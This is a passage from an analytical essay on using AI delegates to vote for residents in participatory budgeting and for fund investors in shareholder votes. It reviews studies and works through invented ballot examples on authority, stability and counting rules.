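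The study shows that a user's satisfaction is not enough to validate a delegate, but it can't show that helping to build a delegate causes overtrust. It had only 12 participants and no comparison group with ready-made delegates, and such a group might have been just as trusting. People's views on unfamiliar energy questions may also have shifted between the interview and the later survey.

*Project Deal* supports the same conclusion with more participants and a clearer standard. Anthropic ran the market four times and, in two runs, randomly gave some participants the weaker model. They got objectively worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as participants with the stronger model did (4.06 versus 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair). Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these runs and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred their results with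 the weaker one.

They noticed one mistake easily. A delegate that couldn't check in with its user before the deal bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but missed that he didn't need a second one, which he could have quickly told it. A budget delegate could make the same kind of error by giving points to a second playground two streets from the first.

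### What people have reason to tell a delegate

Even a delegate that listens well depends on what its user tells it, and telling it takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model how much two people would reveal if each weighed this effort against the result. A delegate that knows nothing about its user reports the model default. The more the user reveals, the closer it gets to what they want:

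delegate's report = *w* × the user's wish + (1 − *w*) × the default

The weight *w* runs from 0, when the user says nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and the one they wanted, plus a penalty for the effort.

Suppose the two people are neighbours deciding how many of ten points to give a playground, with a default of five. The table uses a cost function from Chen and colleagues' simulations, −ln(1 − *w*), which is infinite at complete disclosure.

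| What the neighbours want | Weight *w* for each | Delegates report | Decision | Average of their real wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.89 | 7.7 and 2.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.67 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 8 |

Neighbours who disagree tell their delegates more about what they want, because each has to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own preference. Their delegates' errors then cancel out. When neighbours agree, each tells their delegate less and relies partly on the other, so the playground gets seven points even though both want it to get eight.

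The problem gets worse in a larger group. If 100 neighbours all want eight points and each delegate supplies a hundredth of the average, the same numbers imply that none of them gains enough to justify telling their delegate anything, so the decision stays at five, which nobody wants. Real people would probably tell their delegates more, just as many people vote even though one vote rarely changes the result. The model also assumes that people know the default and each other's wishes, and it covers only how much they reveal, not whether they lie.

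Someone whose wishes are close to the default can say nothing and still get a fairly accurate delegate. The further a person's wishes are from the default, the more they have to explain. If the default suits well-off residents better, as the errors of digital twins suggest it might, poorer residents would need to spend more time to be represented equally well.

Delegates still reduce the total loss in this model when attending in person takes enough time and trouble. For both pairs of neighbours, "enough" means that attending would be about as bad for each person as missing their target by one and a half points.

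### Shareholders who don't vote

The argument for delegates is strongest where hardly anyone takes part now. Many people own shares through investment funds, and the fund's manager usually casts their votes. Some managers let investors choose a voting policy instead, but when Vanguard tried this, only 2 percent of eligible investors signed up. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views and votes on every proposal.

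For each investor, the representative estimates the probability that they would support the proposal. The fund weights these probabilities by how much money each investor has put in and adds them up. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each estimate to a yes or a no first, and this choice can reverse the result. In this invented example, three investors own the whole fund:

| Share of the fund | Estimated chance of support | Contribution without rounding | Contribution with rounding |
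|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 24% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 27% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9% | 10% |
| Total support | | **60%** | **40%** |

If the fund votes all its shares with the majority, rounding the estimates changes its vote from support to opposition. The unrounded estimates reflect how unsure the representative is about an investor's vote, whereas an expressive ballot, which they resemble, records how strongly the investor feels. An investor who cares a lot but has told the representative little could get the same estimate of 0.4 as one who barely cares.

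Under the proposal, investors would receive a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct the representative's understanding of their views. This gives them more control than they have when a manager votes alone. But if the notice arrives after the vote, a correction can only help with later votes. Fulay and colleagues also raise the possibility of predicting how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. That would make it harder for investors to object, because an unexpected vote could be an error or the vote they would cast if they were better informed.

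They acknowledge that it is unclear who would be legally accountable when a representative misstates an investor's wishes, and that people might disengage further. But most small investors are already disengaged, so there is less participation to lose than in a city vote. The proposal has not been tried, although the rules in the United States are becoming more flexible. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports new guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Advisers who run index funds and similar products may stop voting, pass the decision on to investors, or copy other shareholders' votes.

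A shareholder vote is also a poor model for a city because investors have influence in proportion to their money. That is normal for a company, but participatory budgeting is meant to avoid it.

### Reach against control

Some evidence suggests that human control makes results worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which people could get help from an AI adviser or coach, or let an AI delegate act for them. The same model powered all three, but delegates seemed to bring larger gains, because people changed or ignored much of what the adviser and coach suggested. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did.

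This result doesn't carry over easily to a budget vote. The researchers could tell when overriding the AI was a mistake because they could measure how much each player gained in the negotiation. No outside measure can show that a resident was wrong to move three points from the trees to the ramps. Her correction is the best available evidence of what she wants, even if she would answer differently next week.

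Delegates are useful to people with no time, confidence or expertise, and could be an improvement for residents who would otherwise have no say. Anthis and colleagues' participants preferred a delegate to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone, though the ratings of 7.6 and 6.9 suggest that a delegate is worse than attending for residents who would otherwise attend. But people who don't have time to vote are also unlikely to have time to check a delegate's work. Over 90 percent of Habermolt's users never revised an opinion, even though they had chosen to join an experimental platform for discussing public questions. People who use a delegate because they don't want to be involved in the vote would probably make corrections even less often.

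On current evidence, then, delegates that act in their users' absence don't meet the authority condition in premise 4. Signing up shows that a user agrees to have a delegate, but not that they accept a particular ballot, and a right to correct the ballot later adds little if hardly anyone uses that right. A draft that the user sees and accepts before the count can meet the condition, though reviewing it takes up some of the time the delegate was supposed to save.

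The ballot format affects how long it takes a user to check her delegate's vote. She can check a ten-point ballot by looking at the few projects that got points and the few she expected to see there, but she has to read a discussion to find out whether her delegate was "steamrolled" in it.

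## Ballot designs for preferences that may be unstable

A resident can check a ten-point ballot quickly, but she may never look at it, and its points may depend on how the developer questioned the delegate. A city that still wanted to use delegates could change the ballot in at least five ways:

| Change | Condition it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person divides the points and the AI only explains the options | Authority | Saves the person little time |
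| The AI drafts and the person must confirm | Authority | Loses people who never respond |
| The delegate answers in several formats, and only differences that survive count | Stability | Discards weak but real preferences |
| The delegate may leave points unspent | Stability | Can cost the person influence |
| The city counts human and AI-written ballots separately | Independence, by exposing shared errors | Produces results that may conflict |

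There seem to be no published tests of these changes in a real budget vote, so the evidence comes from simulations and related tasks.

### Leaving the points to the person

If a resident divides the points herself, the ballot has her authority even if she would answer differently next week. The AI could tell her what a playground costs to maintain or which streets the ramps would serve, but it would no longer supply any points. This also makes ballots more independent of one another, though a thousand residents might still read the same slanted explanation. A city could check for this by giving a random group of residents a list of projects without the AI's explanations and comparing their average points with everyone else's.

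Anthis and colleagues ran the closest test, a direct discussion that participants preferred to having a delegate. But the AI agents in the discussion argued for positions instead of explaining options, and an AI system still wrote the final budget. Some people also want less work, and those who preferred to let a single AI write the budget tended to describe that process as "clear" and "easy".

### Drafts that don't count until someone confirms them

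On Habermolt, a delegate's submission stands unless its user changes it. A city could instead count a draft only once the resident approves it. If residents approved drafts as rarely as Habermolt's users revised opinions, 1,000 delegates would produce about 90 ballots. Approving is easier than revising, so the number would probably be higher, but some approvals would come from people who hadn't read the draft.

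A draft can also change what people want, as it seems to have done for the participant who came to share their energy delegate's view of a tariff. As a safeguard, residents could name their two favourite projects before seeing the draft. If the draft gave those projects few points, the form could show the conflict before accepting an approval. To measure the draft's influence, a city could have a random half of residents divide the points themselves before seeing it.

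### Counting only what survives a change of format

Repeating the same question removes only random noise, so a stability check has to vary the question. Ford and colleagues advise developers to audit a model on their own kind of task, choose one that does well, and compare its judgments with real people's where possible.

Here is how such a check could work on an invented ballot. A city has $100,000 for ramps, a playground and tree planting, which cost $50,000 each, and it funds the two projects with the most points. The other 99 residents have given 400 points to the ramps and 295 to each of the other two, so the last ballot decides the second winner. That resident's delegate fills in five ballots from the same interview:

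| How the delegate answers | Ramps | Playground | Trees | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides ten points | 6 | 3 | 1 | Ramps, playground |
| Divides ten points, with the list reversed | 6 | 1 | 3 | Ramps, trees |
| Compares projects in pairs | 5 | 4 | 1 | Ramps, playground |
| Estimates what she would pay for each | 7 | 2 | 1 | Ramps, playground |
| Rates each project separately | 5 | 2 | 3 | Ramps, trees |
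| **Range of points** | 5–7 | 1–4 | 1–3 | |
| **Share of draws in which it wins** | 100% | 60% | 40% | |

The ramps come first on every ballot, but the order of the playground and the trees changes between formats. Averaging the five ballots gives the ramps 5.8 points, the playground 2.4 and the trees 1.8, which would fund the playground even though the trees rank above it in two of the five formats. A ballot that kept only the differences found in all five formats might give the ramps six points and the others two each. The playground and the trees would then tie at 297, and the delegate could ask the resident just one question, which of the two she prefers.

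The 60 percent depends on which formats the developer included, so it is not the probability that she prefers the playground. Without the payment question, the playground and the trees would each win half of the draws. Agreement between formats also does not show that the delegate is right, since all five ballots could share the same error.

Discarding small differences can also distort the totals in a large vote. If 1,000 residents each prefer the playground by one point, but their delegates discard that difference because they can't establish it reliably, the playground loses a real lead of 1,000 points.

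To check a whole electorate, the city should switch every delegate to the same format at once. If reversing the list moves two points from the playground to the trees on each of 100 ballots, the playground loses 200 points and the trees gain 200. If each delegate instead used a format chosen at random, every count would contain a similar mix of formats, and the result could look stable even though the choice of format decided it.

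Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) ran a related check on human votes in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*. They took 460 real elections in which people had ticked projects, randomly altered some of the ticks, and recounted. A project's funding probability is the share of these recounts in which it wins. In a 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, a Warsaw neighbourhood, flipping 0.24 percent of the entries changed the set of winners in more than half of the recounts.

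Equal shares was more sensitive than a greedy count. The table shows in how many of the 460 elections a given level of noise, or less, was enough to change the winners in most recounts:

| Counting rule | Noise of 5% or less | Noise of 25% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by number of votes | 17 | 77 |
| Greedy, by votes relative to cost | 41 | 128 |
| Phragmén's rule | 47 | 151 |
| Equal shares | 75 | 187 |

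This seems to contradict Majumdar and colleagues, who found that AI-written ballots reproduced the human outcome better under proportional rules. But they measured how similar the two outcomes were, while this table counts any change at all. Equal shares funds many small projects, so at least one can easily change. On average, more than 95 percent of the original winners still won under every rule.

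Boehmer and colleagues recommend such an analysis after every vote and suggest that a city might fund extra projects that effectively tied with a winner. But with AI delegates, an analysis that assumes random noise would understate the risk, because the delegates often err in the same direction.

### Letting the delegate leave points unspent

When the interview doesn't settle how to divide the ten points, a delegate that must use all of them has to guess. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models noticed when they had too little information to infer a preference. In one task, the models knew how someone ranked single items and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. If one bundle has the favourite item and the other has several good ones, the ranking doesn't determine which the person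 would prefer. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held one item and the other held 20, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

If a resident of the original neighbourhood ranked the road first, a budget delegate with the same habit might assume she would rather have the $100,000 road than the playground and the ramps together, even if she had never said so.

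Allowing the delegate to abstain can produce the opposite error. When Hosseini and colleagues added the option "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at recognising unanswerable comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the option even when the answer followed from the stated preferences. These models are old now, and newer ones may judge this better. Some models that Mahajan and colleagues tested gave neutral answers almost every time, and as delegates they would leave their users with almost no influence on the result.

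What an unspent point costs depends on the counting rule. Suppose a delegate gives the ramps five points and the playground two, and leaves three unspent:

- A greedy rule counts seven points from this resident and ten from her neighbour.
- Under the transfer rule, if her share of the budget is $1,000, $300 of it supports nothing.
- Under equal shares, she may gain, because she pays less towards a project that wins anyway and has more money left for later ones.

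A company could exploit equal shares by telling its delegates to hold points back. Cities could prevent this by rescaling every ballot to ten points, but that would remove the uncertainty delegates were trying to report.

It would be better to return the unspent points to the resident with a short question and a deadline. The delegate should also record what its answer depends on. If it depends on whether the kerbs are already low, the city can supply that fact, but no further information is needed if the resident likes both options equally.

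### Publishing separate counts

Counting human and AI-written ballots separately can reveal a shared default that would be hard to see in the combined total, though it doesn't make any ballot more independent. In this invented vote, 60 residents fill in their own ballots and 40 use AI delegates. The projects and budget are the same as in the five-ballot example, and the top two projects win again.

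| Ballots counted | Ramps | Playground | Trees | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 written by residents | 240 | 240 | 120 | Ramps, playground |
| 40 written by delegates | 120 | 60 | 220 | Trees, ramps |
| All 100 | 360 | 300 | 340 | Ramps, trees |

The delegates' ballots replace the playground with the trees. To find out whether this is a model default or what their users want, the city could ask a random sample of the 40 users to fill in their own ballots before seeing their delegates' versions. If the sampled users also give the trees about 5.5 points each, the delegates are probably right.

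Anthis and colleagues had the same people take part directly on some topics and through a delegate on others, so their experiment can't show whether the two methods would fund different things.

The city would need to announce in advance which count is binding, or the losing side could demand the other one. Separate counts could also reveal how someone voted if only a few people in a district used delegates.

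### Inferring preferences from free text

All five changes keep the points and the fixed list of projects, so the ballot still omits reasons and conditions. Residents could add these in free text, but someone would then have to turn the text into a decision. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every automated summary determines what gets left out. She wants summaries that are faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and can be traced to the original evidence and challenged by the people they represent. Point totals are easy to trace, since anyone with the ballots can redo the count.

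In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) tested whether models could choose projects from text. They used 24 sets of ballots, each with about 75 voters, from Fairstein and colleagues' Mechanical Turk experiment. Three models chose projects based on either the numerical votes, descriptions of those votes in ordinary language, or only each voter's age, sex and education. A score of 1 means that the chosen projects gave voters as much of what they supported as a greedy count that takes cost into account would.

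| What the model received | Average score | Share of usable results |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical votes | 0.67 | 80% |
| Votes described in text | 0.70 | 75% |
| Age, sex and education only | 0.68 | 72% |

On average, models scored slightly higher from text than from numbers. But the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.90 from numbers and 0.79 from text when prompted to treat the task as an optimisation problem.

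The small advantage can't show that text preserves more of what people want, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the numerical votes and had no real reasons or conditions to include. The models also did about as well without any votes, which is worrying because they could have chosen broadly attractive projects without learning much about these voters. In one set-up, their guesses from demographics included 31 to 47 percent of the most popular quarter of projects, compared with about 25 percent for random guesses.

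The models also made basic budgeting mistakes. One submitted five projects costing about $816,000 on a $500,000 budget, although it had cut the list to three in its explanation. On another set of ballots, the same model stopped after spending $137,000 of its $500,000. These models are several generations old, and ordinary software can enforce a budget anyway.

The larger problem is that the model both interpreted what each person wanted and chose which projects won. In a safer version, the model would convert each person's text into points and show them those points, and a published rule would then determine the winners. This keeps people's written reasons for later use, but the model still sets how many points "I can't get to the shops" is worth until the person corrects it.

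### Reporting disagreement instead of a winner

A city may not need a verdict yet, and *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. A language model can propose who a policy question affects and which values each of them holds. AI agents then debate as these stakeholders. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. The final report evaluates each position under several value systems, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

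For the neighbourhood, such a report could show that drivers and wheelchair users disagree about who should be able to reach the shops, which the point totals don't reveal. But the stakeholders are simulated, and the model can select which ones to include. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later steps can't recover a perspective missing at the start. A good argument could also fail because the agent playing that stakeholder didn't defend it well. The researchers say the output is no substitute for consulting the population. They describe ways to test the system on past policy debates but give no results.

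*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a 2026 study, sets out checks that such systems need. The agents should reproduce how opinions vary across demographic groups, and researchers should test whether agents change position because of what others say or would have done so anyway. Replacing KITA's invented stakeholders with delegates for real residents would let residents correct their delegates, but it would bring back the problems of fidelity and authority.

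### Selecting a proportional set of statements

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and used GPT-4o to turn their written answers into five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. The method looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the list, sets that group aside, and repeats the search with the remaining people.

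The aim is a guarantee similar to those of proportional counting rules. With *n* people and *k* statements, each person *i* is matched to a statement *ω*(*i*), and each statement represents about *n*/*k* people. The list fails if there is a group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, another statement *α* and a rating *θ* such that

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u<sub>i</sub>*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*,

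where *u<sub>i</sub>* is how well a statement captures person *i*'s view. In other words, no group large enough to deserve a statement can point to one that all its members would rate at some level that none of their assigned statements reaches.

When a new sample of 100 people rated the statements matched to them, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one rated theirs below "well", the midpoint of the scale. This is much better evidence than a simulated debate, because real people judged the statements.

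The guarantee assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In a test on statements people had already rated, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o also struggled to identify groups of people who would agree, so Fish and colleagues used a separate clustering method.

A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, works out how such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predictions can be off by one rating level, and the model's statements win at least 80 percent of the support that the best possible statements would. With no other errors, the guarantee covers only groups of 25 or more, rather than 20 or more. Even such a group could end up with statements its members rate two levels lower than one they would all support.

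The follow-up also limits the total number of words, so that the share given to each view can reflect how many people hold it. If nine people agree and a tenth person holds the opposite view, giving the two views statements of equal length would be misleading. The stronger version of the rule gives nine tenths of the words to the majority's view. The method was more proportional than four alternatives on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, but the results were judged by GPT-4o with another prompt rather than by the residents.

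A set of statements can record people's reasons and conditions, as well as ideas that aren't on the shortlist, all of which points leave out. It can also show disagreement, unlike a single consensus statement. The drawback is that the model writes the options and predicts who supports them. Residents could rate the statements themselves instead of relying on the model's predictions.

The statements also have no prices and don't specify what to build. A city could use them earlier in the process to draft projects. Staff would then estimate the cost of each project, and residents would vote on them with points.
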